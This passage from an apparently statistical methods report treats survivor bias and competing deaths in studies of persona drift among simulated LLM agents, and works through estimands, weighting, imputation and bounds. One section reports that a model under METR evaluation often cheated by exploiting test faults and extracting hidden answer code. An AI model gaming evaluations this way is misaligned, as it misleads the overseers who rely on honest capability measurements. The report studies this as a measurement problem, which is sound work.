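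The cause of the falling failure rate matters less for prediction. Li and colleagues turned an accelerated failure time model into a warning system and tested it on 140 conversations. It raised an alert before the error in 76 per cent of the conversations that failed, and raised a false alert in 19 per cent of those that did not. A conversation that has lasted may be less likely to fail, whether it became robust or was robust from the start. But a developer who exposed a model to abrupt changes to make it more stable would be relying on the causal claim.

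### When death comes before drift

Claim-or-defer agents almost always leave by eating or by reaching the end, and only 15 of the 84,540 trajectories were invalid. In a simulated world, an agent can also die before it drifts, as Hale often did in MicroVerse. Death is a competing event, meaning that it prevents the event under study, in this case drift, from happening. This differs from censoring, as when a conversation runs out of budget but could still have failed later if the budget had been larger.

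The usual remedy is to calculate the cumulative incidence, the share of all starting agents that have drifted by a given step:

F(t) = S(0) · h_drift(1) + S(1) · h_drift(2) + … + S(t − 1) · h_drift(t)

In this formula, S(t) is the share of agents that have neither drifted nor died by step t, with S(0) = 1, and h_drift is the probability that one of those agents drifts. Suppose agents in two worlds, one harsh and one mild, have a 10 per cent chance of drifting at each step. Their chance of dying first is 20 per cent in the harsh world and 5 per cent in the mild one.

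| After 10 steps | Harsh world | Mild world |
|---|---|---|
| Drifted, if deaths count as censoring | 65% | 65% |
| Drifted, by cumulative incidence | 32% | 54% |
| Died without drifting | 65% | 27% |
| Neither | 3% | 20% |

Treating deaths as censoring gives an estimate of 65 per cent in both worlds, twice the share of agents that actually drifted in the harsh one. This is the share that would have drifted if no agents had died, assuming that those that died would have drifted at the same rate as the others. The cumulative incidence is the share that actually drifted, but a reader could take its lower value in the harsh world as a sign that hardship keeps personas stable. A study should therefore also report the hazard of drift among living agents, which is 10 per cent in both worlds.

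*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) criticises existing studies of delayed gratification in agents for modelling only one kind of final event. It recommends the Aalen-Johansen estimator, which calculates cumulative incidence when some agents are censored, for example because their budget ran out. The same approach would improve the analysis of the marshmallow experiment's rationales by treating eating on impulse, eating from fatigue and eating after weighing costs as competing events, each with its own hazard among the agents still waiting. A fall in the impulsive share of exits can't show whether impulsive exits became rarer or the other kinds became more common.

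When every agent either dies or reaches the end of the run, the final cumulative incidence of drift is the number of agents that drifted divided by the number that started. MicroVerse's shares of agents with changed boundaries are cumulative incidences, provided that no agent later undid its changes. To calculate the hazard of drift, a researcher would also need to know when each agent died.

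## What should a study estimate when some agents no longer exist?

A researcher can count deaths and first failures without scoring dead agents. But measuring how far agents have drifted by step 200 requires scores from step 200, which dead agents don't have. The researcher therefore has to define the study's estimand, the exact quantity it will estimate, including how it treats deaths, before choosing a statistical correction.

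Corrections for missing data estimate a value that exists but nobody recorded, and an agent that no longer exists has no such value. For the same reason, Herbert and colleagues advise against filling in outcomes for patients who have died. In 2003, the statisticians Zhang and Rubin marked a dead person's outcome with an asterisk instead of a number. *Estimating the palliative effect of percutaneous endoscopic gastrostomy in an observational registry*, a study of feeding tubes, uses their notation.

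Several answers can be correct for the same data, and no correction can make them agree because they measure different things. In the earlier example where only group A becomes kinder, the kindness scores of its 50 agents rise from 50 to 70, while the 50 agents in group B stay at 50. Then 40 agents from group A and 10 from group B die. The survivors changed by an average of +4, while all 100 agents changed by an average of +10 up to their last recorded state. Of the original 100 agents, 40 survived and stayed within 10 points of their starting score.

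A researcher who doesn't choose an estimand may get whichever one the software implies. *Longitudinal Data with Follow-up Truncated by Death* (Kurland, Johnson and colleagues, 2010) shows this with four invented people who take a yearly test of mental ability, scored from 0 to 100.

| Person | Score at 70 | Score at 72 | Score at 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| B | 84 | 80 | 74 |
| C | 84 | 76 | dead |
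| D | 65 | 35 | dead |

Nobody's score improves, but a straight line fitted to all the yearly scores rises by 0.92 points a year because C and D, who die, had lower scores on average. Following only the survivors, A and B, gives a loss of 1 point a year. A random-effects model, a standard tool for repeated measurements, estimates a trend for each person and in effect continues the trends of C and D after their deaths. Kurland and colleagues imitate this by extending each person's line to age 75, which gives an average loss of 5.25 points a year and a final score for D of −10, below the bottom of the scale.

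A real model would extrapolate less steeply, but the gap can still be large. Kurland and colleagues also analysed 3,814 people aged 70 or over, 36 per cent of whom died during the study. For someone who joined at 70, a random-effects model gave an expected score of 77 at age 79, compared with 87 among people still alive at that age.

### Five candidate estimands

The average among surviving agents, avg(Yₜ | S = 1), describes the group that remains at time t. In 2005, Kurland and Heagerty proposed a method for modelling it, which they called regression conditioning on being alive. In the example with 100 agents, this average rises from 50 to 54. However, it can rise even when no individual improves, as it does for the four invented people. A researcher can instead use the survivors' average change from their own starting scores, avg(D | S = 1), but this still leaves out the agents that did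 not survive.

A study can include every agent by using each one's last score. If T is the last step at which an agent is alive, the estimand is

avg(Y_T − Y₀)

which is +10 in the example. The drawback is that agents have different amounts of time to change. Suppose every agent drifts by 1 point every 10 steps, but agents live for 40 steps in a harsh world and 100 in a mild one. Their average drift is then 4 points in the harsh world and 10 in the mild one, although they drift at the same pace. Zhao, Stensrud and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference for All*, warn that such comparisons can differ from zero even when a treatment has no direct effect on the outcome. Dividing each agent's change by its lifetime solves the problem here, but only because the pace is constant.

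Another option is the change that agents would have shown if nobody had died:

avg(Yₜ if no agent dies − Y₀)

The result depends on what the dead agents would have done. The average change would be +10 if the 50 dead agents in the example had stayed as they were, but +18 if the 40 from group A had each gained another 20 points. In medicine this estimand is often hard to justify. *The estimands framework*, a guide to drug-trial methods, notes that researchers usually can't specify how patients in a cancer study would avoid death.

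A programmer can prevent an agent's death in several ways. If agents die when they run out of water, for example, the software could refill an agent's water when it reaches zero, let the agent carry on without water, or supply plenty from the start. The agent would live through different events in each case and might drift differently. The researcher therefore needs to specify which case "the drift if no agent had died" refers to.

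A composite estimand makes death part of the outcome. One version is the share of all starting agents that are alive and have changed by at most 10 points:

P(S = 1 and D between −10 and +10)

In the example, 40 per cent of agents survived and changed by no more than 10 points. This measure gives every agent a definite result, but it doesn't distinguish the 50 agents that died from the 10 survivors that changed too much. The limit of 10 points is also arbitrary, and a limit of 20 would raise the share to 50 per cent. Giving dead agents a score is even more arbitrary. If each scored 0, the average would fall from 50 to 27, although no agent became less caring.

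Counting death as a failure makes more sense in medicine than in a study of personas, where an agent may die because it kept to its persona. In Masumori and Ikegami's poison test, the agents that obeyed their instructions walked towards poison they had been told would kill them. A composite outcome of "obedient and alive" would count them as failures, along with the agents that gave up on the task.

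The survivor average causal effect compares two conditions, such as a harsh world and a mild one, among agents that would survive in both:

avg(D in the harsh world − D in the mild world | alive in both)

The survivor average causal effect can't be calculated for the 100 agents above, because they live in only one world. But it gives the right answer in the earlier comparison of impressionable agents in a rich and a poor world, where poverty seemed to cause 6 points of drift. The 50 agents that survive in the poor world would also survive in the rich one, and their average change is −16 in both, so the effect is 0.

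### Strategies from drug trials

Regulators and drug companies have agreed on how to make this choice in clinical trials. They wrote their guideline, ICH E9(R1), through the International Council for Harmonisation. The FDA's edition, *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), tells researchers to start from the question, define the estimand, and only then choose a method of analysis.

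The guideline separates intercurrent events from missing data. An intercurrent event happens after treatment begins and changes what later measurements mean or whether they exist. Death is an example, while a patient's withdrawal from the study only leaves data missing. So an agent's death from thirst should be addressed when defining the estimand, and a lost network connection should be handled in the analysis. The guideline describes five strategies for intercurrent events, four of which can apply to death.

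| Estimand | Strategy in ICH E9(R1) | Result for the 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average among the living | none of the five | 54, up from 50 |
| Change up to the last recorded state | while alive | +10 |
| Change if nobody had died | hypothetical | +10 or +18, depending on the assumption |
| Alive and within 10 points of the start | composite | 40 of 100 |
| Survivor average causal effect | principal stratum | needs a second condition |

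The remaining strategy, treatment policy, uses the later measurement whether or not the event occurred. This has no meaning for death, because there is no later measurement. It can work for a temporary shutdown, as in the Energy Society, where a donation can revive an agent. A study of drift there could use a revived agent's score in the final round, however long it had been inactive. The study would still need one of the other strategies for agents that nobody revived.

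The guideline's strategies do not include the average among survivors, because survival can be part of the outcome. If a treatment saves lives, the FDA considers it inappropriate to summarise the result by that average alone. Under the guideline, researchers should also report how long patients lived when they use a while-alive estimand, and the proportion of patients in the stratum, if known, when they use a principal-stratum estimand.

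According to *Questions to ICH E9 WG* (2025), statisticians still disagree about whether the expected number of deaths or their clinical relevance should determine when a study needs to plan for deaths. In a simulated desert where most agents die, either criterion would call for such planning.

### How much the choice can matter

METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, shows how much results can differ when researchers treat the same event in different ways, although it did not study persona and no agent ceased to exist. METR set out to measure the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. But the model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden methods. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

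| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is more than 23 times the lowest, although the model's attempts are the same. Counting cheating as failure resembles a composite estimand, because the event becomes part of the outcome. Counting it as success resembles the treatment-policy strategy, which uses the recorded result regardless of the event. Discarding the cheating attempts is closest to studying only survivors. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which helps explain the very wide confidence interval.

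METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Counting cheating as failure works for estimating what the model can do by permitted means. It doesn't show how the model would have performed if cheating had been impossible, since the model might then have succeeded honestly in some of those attempts.

### The dispute over principal strata

The survivor average causal effect belongs to a wider approach called principal stratification. James Robins described the idea in 1986, with reservations, and Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin named and promoted it in 2002. Principal stratification sorts individuals by what would happen to them under each of two conditions. Some agents would survive under both conditions, some only under the mild one, some only under the harsh one, and some under neither.

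Supporters focus on agents that would survive in both worlds because only they have a later score in each. The comparison then covers the same agents in both worlds. *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework* (Gonçalves, Yamamoto and Suzuki, 2026) shows that comparing observed survivors doesn't measure a causal effect, because the groups differ in susceptibility.

Critics reply that a study usually can't tell which individuals belong to this group, because each patient receives only one treatment and nobody sees whether they would have survived under the other. Stensrud, Robins and colleagues (2020), in *Conditional separable effects*, add that the group may be highly unusual or may not exist, and that estimating the effect generally requires assumptions that no real experiment could disprove. In the MicroVerse runs with detailed results, no agent survived to the end when the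 water cost was 2 or 3. If those runs are typical, a study couldn't compare agents under the two costs at the end, because none would be left.

Researchers can identify some of the agents that would survive in both conditions if they assume that every agent that survives in one particular condition would also survive in the other. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* makes this assumption about remote care for older patients, so any patient who survives without the care would also survive with it. Similarly, if every agent that survives in a poor world would also survive in a rich one, all survivors of the poor world belong to this group. The survivors of the rich world are a mix of this group and agents that would have died in the poor world. The assumption may be false for agents because more neighbours survive in a rich world, and one of them may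 attack.

Whether an agent would survive under either treatment isn't necessarily a fixed feature of its persona. Gonçalves and colleagues describe people who would survive under either treatment if they were under 60, but not if they were older. Similarly, an agent might survive under both treatments if it started near water and under neither if it started far away. Because a model's replies vary randomly, the same agent can also survive one run and die in the next. A study therefore needs to define "would survive", for example as survival with a particular random seed or in at least 90 per cent of runs.

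Even perfect estimates could mislead when plotted over time. Zhao and colleagues note that the agents that would survive to step 50 under both conditions are a different group from those that would survive to step 100 under both. A line through the two estimates can therefore rise or fall because the group has changed. To avoid this, a researcher has to follow one group from the start, such as the agents that would reach step 100 under both conditions.

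### Splitting the treatment in two

Stensrud and colleagues propose conditional separable effects as an alternative. To use them, the researcher must divide a treatment into a part that may affect survival and a part that affects the outcome but not survival. In their example, one component of a chemotherapy attacks the cancer and another causes side effects such as diarrhoea and mouth ulcers. They ask how the second component changes quality of life among patients who would survive with the first.

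For agents, suppose a harsh world takes water away faster and also describes the desert in more desperate language. A researcher could run all four combinations of water cost and wording. The effect of the wording at water cost c would be

avg(D with desperate wording − D with plain wording | alive at cost c)

This is meaningful only if the wording doesn't affect which agents survive, a condition called partial isolation. The researcher then knows that the result describes the agents still alive at that water cost.

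Partial isolation can be tested, unlike the assumptions behind principal strata. If agents with desperate wording hoard more water and survive more often at the same cost, the condition is false. But equal survival rates don't prove it true, because the two wordings might kill equal numbers of agents, with one killing mostly generous agents and the other mostly selfish ones.

The conditional separable effect equals the survivor average causal effect under two further assumptions. Every agent that would survive in the harsh world must also survive in the mild one, and the water cost must affect drift only by killing agents. The second assumption is doubtful, since thirst could change an agent's behaviour long before it dies. Stensrud and colleagues consider the equivalent assumption implausible for many cancer treatments, because a growing tumour also causes pain.

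They also argue more broadly that if a researcher can't describe a plausible way to separate the two parts, it is unclear what an effect on the outcome apart from survival would mean in practice. This objection is easier to answer for software than for drugs, because water costs and prompt wording are separate settings. But the method then measures the effect of the wording rather than scarcity as a whole, and it still leaves out agents that die.

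Zhao and colleagues try to include everyone by comparing each individual only over the time it would be alive in both conditions. One version uses the last step of that shared period. If an agent would live for 40 steps in the harsh world and 100 in the mild one, this version compares its drift at step 40 in both. If the agent drifts 1 point every 10 steps in each world, the difference is 4 − 4 = 0. A separate estimand covers the extra 60 steps in the mild world, when the agent drifts another 6 points.

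This removes the bias from unequal lifetimes, but it requires knowing how long the same individual would live in each world. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the comparison may be uneven at the last shared step, because the agent in the harsh world is about to die while its counterpart has 60 steps left. Any difference could reflect a final crisis rather than a lasting change in persona.

### Matching the estimand to the question

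For the safety of a deployed population, the average among agents still running can be the right choice, because users meet only those agents. Brilleman and colleagues note that in studies of older people, deaths remove people from the population as well as from the study, whereas withdrawals remove them only from the study. In their Australian data, the proportion of women born between 1921 and 1926 who were current or former smokers fell from 35.3 to 29.6 per cent in the national population over ten years. Smokers had been more likely to die, so an estimate that still included the dead smokers would describe a population that no longer existed.

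This reasoning applies to agents only if they die in the simulation for much the same reasons that operators shut them down in practice. A safety study should also report how many agents are still running and the total harm done by all agents, including those that have died. If an agent burns down several houses and its neighbours then vote to remove it, the average behaviour of the surviving agents improves, but the total harm stays the same.

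To measure the stability of a model's character, a study should estimate how much agents would change if they kept running in a world that the researcher has specified. If the question is whether a persona would last for 200 steps, deaths from thirst are a feature of the world, not of the model. For someone choosing an agent for a long job, a composite outcome is more useful, such as the probability that the agent finishes while still in its role.

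To find out whether scarcity itself changes personas, a researcher needs to compare agents over the same period or among the same survivors. In MicroVerse, raising the water cost from 1 to 2 appeared to reduce drift over whole runs but to increase it over the first 40 ticks.

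## Which statistical corrections work, and what do they assume?

Once researchers have chosen what to estimate, they can use statistical corrections, which use the recorded data to account for the missing scores of agents that left. These corrections work only if the agents that stayed resemble those that left, after allowing for recorded differences, or if the researchers' assumptions about how the two groups differ are correct. Before applying a correction, researchers can run a few checks to see how serious the survivor bias is.

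### Checking for selection

The simplest check is to compare the starting profiles of agents that stayed with those of agents that left. Akasaki and colleagues recommend that researchers report the characteristics of the people they exclude. Among the British civil servants they followed, those in the highest employment grade took part in 86.1 per cent of survey rounds while alive, compared with 66.2 per cent for those in the lowest. Researchers who study agents can compare profiles in more detail because they wrote the profiles.

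In a small simulation, a significance test can easily miss a large difference. Suppose 2 of 8 helpful agents survive, compared with 10 of 17 others. The helpful agents survive at less than half the rate of the others, but chance alone would leave two or fewer helpful survivors in about one run in eight. Researchers should therefore report the size of the difference along with the test result.

Plotting average scores by time of exit can reveal selection that doesn't show up in the starting profiles. In the earlier example where only group A becomes kinder, every agent starts with a score of 50. The 50 agents in group A then rise to 70, and 40 of them die, along with 10 from group B. If the researcher recorded scores just before the deaths, the plot would show the survivors' average rising from 50 to 54 and the average of the agents about to die rising from 50 to 66.

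Researchers can also align agents' records by the time remaining before death, an approach Kurland and colleagues describe for studies of terminal decline, the loss of mental ability in the last years of life. If personas change mainly in an agent's last few steps, the crisis that kills the agent may also change its persona. Kurland and colleagues note that grouping people by time of death uses future information to describe earlier scores. The method can therefore help explain a finished run, but it can't be applied to an agent that is still running.

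### Negative controls

A negative control is a characteristic that the condition under study can't change. If it differs between two conditions by more than chance would explain, the two groups contain different kinds of individuals. Country of birth could be one in the Australian study of older women. In a simulation, a researcher could compare the survivors of each condition on a fixed trait, such as the persona's occupation. The trait has to be related to survival, because a random label would look balanced even under severe selection.

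*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses negative controls to show that groups of simulated people can also differ when nobody leaves. If a persona gives only a person's age and sex, the model infers everything else from the conversation, including from the part that the researcher varies. In one example from the paper, a simulated 30-year-old man talks to one of two health coaches. A coach who uses technical language may lead the model to play a serious athlete, while one who speaks in general terms may lead it to play someone less active.

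Suppose athletes would rate either coach 6 out of 10 and less active people would rate either coach 8. If athletes make up 80 per cent of the technical coach's conversations and 20 per cent of the other coach's, the average ratings are 6.4 and 7.6. The other coach appears 1.2 points better, although each kind of user would rate the two equally.

Lin and colleagues tested six models in three settings. In one, a simulated user read one of two slanted statements about immigration and then said how much priority the government should give to reducing illegal immigration. In the other two, the user talked to an LLM that praised or criticised a book or film, and then said how likely it was to read or watch it. In separate copies of each conversation, the researchers asked about negative controls such as the user's race, citizenship and political party. They measured the difference between the two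 conditions with the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ · Σ |P(answer in condition 1) − P(answer in condition 0)|

The sum covers all possible answers. If 70 per cent of users call themselves Democrats after one statement and 40 per cent after the other, and the rest call themselves Republicans, the distance is 0.3. The distance is 0 when the two statements produce the same distribution of answers and 1 when the two distributions don't overlap.

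Most models gave clearly different answers in the two conditions, so the simulated users had changed in ways that real participants could not. In the film setting, however, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B, which Lin and colleagues describe as the smallest and oldest models, showed very little difference. Lin and colleagues suggest that stronger models drift more because they are better at inferring a coherent person from the context. The survey results fit this explanation less well, since Gemma-3-4B had a particularly large distance between the two conditions there.

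Some of the measured distance is due to chance, because the formula can't give a negative result. For a trait that splits users evenly, the expected distance without drift is about 0.10 with 30 answers per condition and 0.25 with five. Lin and colleagues ran 30 trials per persona and condition for most models but only five for Gemini 3 Flash, so its distances are hard to compare with those of the other models.

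To reduce the drift, the researchers asked the simulated users in both conditions further questions, chose one set of answers at random for each persona, and added it to that persona in both conditions. They then repeated the experiment with the more detailed personas. In the survey, adding general facts such as region, income and education at first increased the distance for several models. Adding religion and then answers to questions about the study's topic usually reduced it, though it barely changed for some models, mainly GPT-OSS-20B. The measured effect of the statements and recommendations also shifted over the first few rounds and then settled, which suggests that the original estimates partly reflected a difference between users.

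A negative control has to change when the persona drifts, but not in response to the condition itself. One of the survey's controls was how much priority the government should give to economic inequality, but a real person might change their answer after reading about immigration. Race is less likely to change for that reason, but it may stay the same while more relevant traits drift.

In a study with deaths, a researcher could check a negative control in two ways. One is to compare the traits written in the survivors' original personas, which shows only whether different agents survived. The other is to ask the survivors about traits their personas leave open, which can also show whether the model has filled in those traits differently. Lin and colleagues' experiments had no attrition, so they measure only differences in how the model fills in traits.

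### Three kinds of missing data

The choice of correction depends on why scores are missing. Statisticians use three classes, based on work by Donald Rubin in 1976.

| Class | What leaving depends on | Example with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Neither recorded nor unrecorded data | A power cut stops a random tenth of conversations |
| Missing at random | Recorded data only | Talkative personas exhaust their budget sooner, but among equally talkative agents, those that leave have drifted no more than the others |
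| Missing not at random | Unrecorded data, even after allowing for what was recorded | Models that have just slipped out of their role give answers that the software can't read |

Scores are "missing at random" if the recorded data account for every difference between agents that leave and agents that stay that is relevant to the missing scores. The name is misleading, because the two groups may still differ greatly. Whether scores are missing at random therefore depends on what the researcher recorded. In the example where only group A becomes kinder, deaths depend on how agents changed. The missing changes are not missing at random if the researcher has only starting scores, but they are if the researcher also has a score from between the change and the deaths.

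Researchers usually can't test whether scores are missing at random, because a test would need the missing scores, so they often have to assume it. *Changes in living arrangements and mortality among older people in China* makes this assumption for 1,958 of 8,175 people whose survival after 2005 is unknown. The assumption can be risky because even a recent measurement doesn't necessarily capture the reason someone left. In Akasaki and colleagues' study, accounting for each person's health scores from the previous survey round did not weaken the link between dropping out and a higher death rate.

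Researchers who study agents can sometimes check the assumption for dropout, for example by reading the answers their software rejected. They can't check it for death, because there is no behaviour after death. In *Longitudinal change in physical functioning and dropout due to death* (2019), Raitanen, Stenholm and colleagues nevertheless consider "missing not at random" the most suitable class available for deaths.

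### Weighting the agents that remain

Inverse probability weighting counts each remaining agent more heavily the less likely agents like it were to remain. If agent i had a probability pᵢ of staying, its weight is 1/pᵢ. The weighted average of a score Y is

Σ (Yᵢ / pᵢ) / Σ (1 / pᵢ)

where both sums cover only the agents that stayed.

In the first of the earlier examples, no agent changes, but 10 of 50 agents with a score of 80 survive, compared with 40 of 50 agents with a score of 20. The survival probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8, so the weights are 5 and 1.25. The weighted average is

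(10 × 5 × 80 + 40 × 1.25 × 20) / (10 × 5 + 40 × 1.25) = 5,000 / 100 = 50

This is the correct average for all 100 agents, whereas the unweighted survivors average 32.

When only group A becomes kinder, weighting works only if the researcher recorded the right score. All 100 agents start at 50, so the starting scores give everyone the same survival probability of 0.5 and the same weight of 2. The survivors' average change remains +4. A score recorded after the change but before the deaths separates the agents at 70 from those at 50. Their weights are then 5 and 1.25, and the average change is

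(10 × 5 × 20 + 40 × 1.25 × 0) / 100 = +10

In a real study, the researcher has to estimate each person's probability of staying, usually with a logistic regression on the recorded data. Metten, Costet and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse probability weighting to handle attrition in cohort studies*, tested 18 sets of predictors in nine scenarios. For each scenario, they simulated 10,000 samples of 1,000 people, about 60 per cent of whom responded. Weighting did not reduce bias compared with analysing only the people who responded, and its estimates were less precise.

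This result is less damaging to weighting than it first appears, because Metten and colleagues estimated the association between an exposure and an outcome, not the average outcome. When response depended only on recorded variables, the unweighted estimate had almost no bias, so weighting had little to correct. When response also depended on the outcome, weighting couldn't remove the bias. In one such scenario, both methods underestimated a true coefficient of 0.5 by 0.02 to 0.03. The simulation's warning applies to a study of whether longer prompts go with more drift, but a group's average can be much more sensitive to who remains, as the difference between 32 and 50 shows.

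Researchers also have to decide whether the remaining agents should represent those that dropped out, those that died, or both. *Biased Exposure–Health Effect Estimates from Selection in Cohort Studies* uses weights to account only for people who left the study alive. In *Trajectories of late‐life job insecurity and labor force participation*, 12.0 per cent of participants died and 22.5 per cent were lost for other reasons. The researchers estimated a weight for each kind of loss and multiplied the two.

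The estimate depends on whether the weights are chosen to represent the survivors or all the original agents. Suppose that, after the deaths in the last example, a crash also erases the final scores of 5 of the 10 survivors from group A. The 45 agents with scores have an average change of +2.2. Doubling the weight of the five group A survivors that still have scores corrects for the lost scores and gives +4, the average for all 50 survivors. To represent all 100 agents, the weights must be 10 for each of those five and 1.25 for each survivor from group B, which gives +10.

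Weighting for deaths describes a population in which nobody dies, which *Assessing quality of life in a randomized clinical trial* calls a "hypothetical drop-out-free population" and which is also known as an immortal cohort. The paper considers this population because comparing only survivors may make a treatment that keeps very ill patients alive look worse than one that lets them die.

But an immortal cohort includes changes that never happened. In the example where survivors become kinder, every survivor gains 18 points after half of the agents have died. With the same weights of 5 and 1.25, the average rises from 50 to 68, as if the 50 dead agents had also gained 18 points. This assumes that the dead agents would have changed like survivors from the same group.

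Weighting fails completely when a whole group dies. If all 50 agents in group A die, the only survivors are from group B, and none of them has changed. No set of weights can turn their average change of 0 into +10. Weighting would also fail for the helpful personas in the detailed MicroVerse run with the lowest water cost, because none of them survived.

A group with few survivors causes similar trouble. If only one agent from group A survives, it gets a weight of 50 and accounts for half of the total weight. By a standard formula for effective sample size, the weighted average is then about as precise as an average of four equally weighted agents, although 41 survived. If that one agent had not changed, the estimate would be 0 instead of +10. Researchers often limit extreme weights. In the study of job insecurity, they truncated weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles. A limit makes the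 estimate more stable but can bring back the bias. Capping weights at 10 in this example would lower the estimate from +10 to +3.3.

Recording the direct cause of death doesn't solve this problem. If agents die when their water reaches zero, their water in the last step predicts deaths perfectly, but no survivor had zero water. The researcher needs an earlier record, from when some agents with the same amount of water went on to live and others to die.

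### Models that fill in missing scores

Mixed models, including the random-effects models described earlier, in effect continue an agent's trend after its death. The shorter the agent's record, the more they rely on data from the rest of the group. Researchers can easily overlook this extrapolation because the software doesn't require them to fill in the missing scores.

Mixed models can distort comparisons between groups with different death rates. In *Methods for handling longitudinal outcome processes truncated by dropout and death* (2017), Wen, Muniz Terrera and Seaman analysed the lung function of Swedish twins aged 80 or older. Deaths accounted for 24 per cent of the planned measurements and dropout for another 27 per cent. A mixed model estimated a steeper decline than appeared in the average scores of twins still taking part. This difference was larger for smokers because more of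 them died, so the model in effect filled in more low scores for them. The mixed model therefore gave a higher estimate of smoking's effect on the rate of decline.

A comparison of harsh and mild simulations could have the same problem, because more agents die in the harsh world and more of its fitted average would therefore come from extrapolation. Mixed models are safer when deaths are unrelated to the score, or when the outcome is still defined after death. *Accommodating informative dropout and death* gives medical costs as an example of such an outcome. The number of thefts an agent commits is also defined after death, because a dead agent commits none.

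Multiple imputation explicitly predicts each missing score several times, with random variation, and the researcher combines the results. Wen and colleagues explain that researchers can use this method to study living people if they delete all scores predicted for times after each person's death. Agent software usually records when each agent died, which makes this step easy.

However, deleting those scores is not enough if deaths depend on unrecorded changes. Suppose a fault stops the questionnaires for some agents at step 50, and agents that become more generous after that tend to die sooner. The agents still alive at step 100 will be less generous than their earlier scores suggest, so the predicted scores will be too high. Wen and colleagues therefore require "independent death", which means that after someone drops out, their risk of dying may depend on recorded scores but not on later,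 unrecorded ones. *Linear Increments with Non‐monotone Missing Data and Measurement Error* shows that an earlier set of conditions for a closely related method was insufficient because it lacked an assumption about deaths.

Wen and colleagues also combine weighting with imputation, in a method that gives a correct answer in large samples if either the model of who drops out or the model of the missing scores is right. *Semi-Parametric Methods of Handling Missing Data in Mortal Cohorts under Non-Ignorable Missingness* instead relaxes the assumption about dropout, allowing it to depend on the unrecorded score at that visit, though not on later scores or the time of death.

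A joint model estimates scores and survival together. A simple version has two equations:

mᵢ(t) = (β₀ + b₀ᵢ) + (β₁ + b₁ᵢ) · t

hᵢ(t) = h₀(t) · exp(−α · mᵢ(t))

Here mᵢ(t) is agent i's score at time t without measurement error, β₀ and β₁ are the group's average starting level and slope, and b₀ᵢ and b₁ᵢ are the agent's deviations from them. The second equation gives the agent's hazard of death, where h₀ is a baseline hazard and α measures how strongly a low score raises the risk.

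Because the two equations share the agent's score, an early death provides information about how that score was changing. Suppose two agents have the same two recorded scores, but one dies soon afterwards. If low scores are associated with death across the group, the model estimates a lower or more steeply falling score for the agent that died. An ordinary mixed model would give both agents the same estimate.

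Raitanen and colleagues compared three methods on 3,992 Finns aged about 90 or over, 57 per cent of whom died during the study. Participants rated their ability to do five everyday tasks, which gave a score from 0 to 15.

| Method | Estimated decline per year for women | How it treats deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Average among participants at each survey | 0.21 | Leaves out people who have died |
| Mixed model | 0.39 | Treats later scores as missing at random |
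| Joint model | 0.59 | Links lower scores to a higher risk of death |

The joint model's estimate is almost three times the figure for survivors. In its survival equation, each point lost multiplied the hazard of death by 1.17, so a five-point loss more than doubled the hazard.

Raitanen and colleagues write that the joint model fully corrects for death, but it does so only if its equations are right. A straight line won't capture a sudden collapse before death, for example. Only about 1,290 people provided direct information about how a person changes, because 67.7 per cent of participants answered only one survey. An agent study can measure each agent many more times, but 25 agents in one run are too few to estimate a complicated link between drift and death with much confidence.

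### How different would the lost agents have to be?

If a researcher can't justify any estimate for the lost agents, another approach is to ask how different they would have to be to overturn the result. Pattern-mixture models group agents by when they left, estimate a separate average for each group, and combine the averages according to group size. With two groups, this gives

avg(D) = P(S = 1) · avg(D | S = 1) + P(S = 0) · avg(D | S = 0)

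If the lost agents' change, avg(D | S = 0), is unknown, the researcher can try a range of values. The value at which the study's conclusion changes is the tipping point. When only group A becomes kinder, half of the agents survive and their average change is +4. The overall average falls to zero if

0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × avg(D | S = 0) = 0

so the lost agents would need an average change of −4. In fact, they changed by +16 before they died, which is why the true average is +10. A researcher who did not know this would have to judge whether −4 was plausible. If the lost agents could have changed by anything from −50 to +50, the scale's limits, the overall average could be anywhere from −23 to +27.

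The tipping point depends heavily on how many agents are missing. If 10 per cent had left, the lost agents would need an average change of −36 to cancel the survivors' +4. If 90 per cent had left, −0.44 would be enough.

When a study loses few runs, this calculation can show that the missing runs could not have cancelled the observed change. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues reported a 3.50-point fall for strong ADHD personas. Even if those personas lost runs at the higher of the study's two rates, scores in the lost runs would have had to rise by about 160 points to cancel the fall, on a scale that ends at 36.

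A researcher can also assign probabilities to the possible differences using a Bayesian prior distribution, which describes what someone considers plausible before analysing the data. *A Bayesian semiparametric approach for inference on the population partly conditional mean* explains how to set a prior for the difference between people who respond and people who don't. Suppose that, in the example, the lost agents' average change differed from the survivors' by between −10 and +10 points, with every value equally likely. The overall change would then have a 90 per cent probability of being positive. This figure depends on the chosen range, because the survivors' scores provide no information about the difference.

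For agents that died, the tipping point should refer to their drift before death. Applying it to later steps means guessing how they would have drifted if they had lived.

### Lee's bounds

A researcher comparing two conditions may be able to find a range for the effect without guessing the missing scores. Lee (2009), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, developed a method for doing this to study the Job Corps, a US job-training programme. The programme's evaluators randomly assigned people to training but could observe wages only for those who had jobs, and training may also have affected who found one. Lee concluded that the range suggested training raised wages.

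Suppose a researcher assigns 100 agents to a control condition and 100 to scarcity. In the control condition, 60 agents survive: 20 with a drift of 0, 20 with +10 and 20 with +20, for an average of +10. Under scarcity, 40 agents survive, with an average drift of +15. Comparing the survivors gives an apparent effect of +5.

Lee's method estimates the survivor average causal effect, which is the average effect on agents that would survive in both conditions. It assumes monotonicity, meaning that every agent that survives under scarcity would also survive in the control condition. All 40 scarcity survivors then belong to the group that would survive in both conditions. Because assignment was random, about 40 control agents should belong to it too, and they must all be among the 60 control survivors. The other 20 or so control survivors would have died under scarcity, but nobody knows which ones.

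The researcher therefore considers the two most extreme possibilities:

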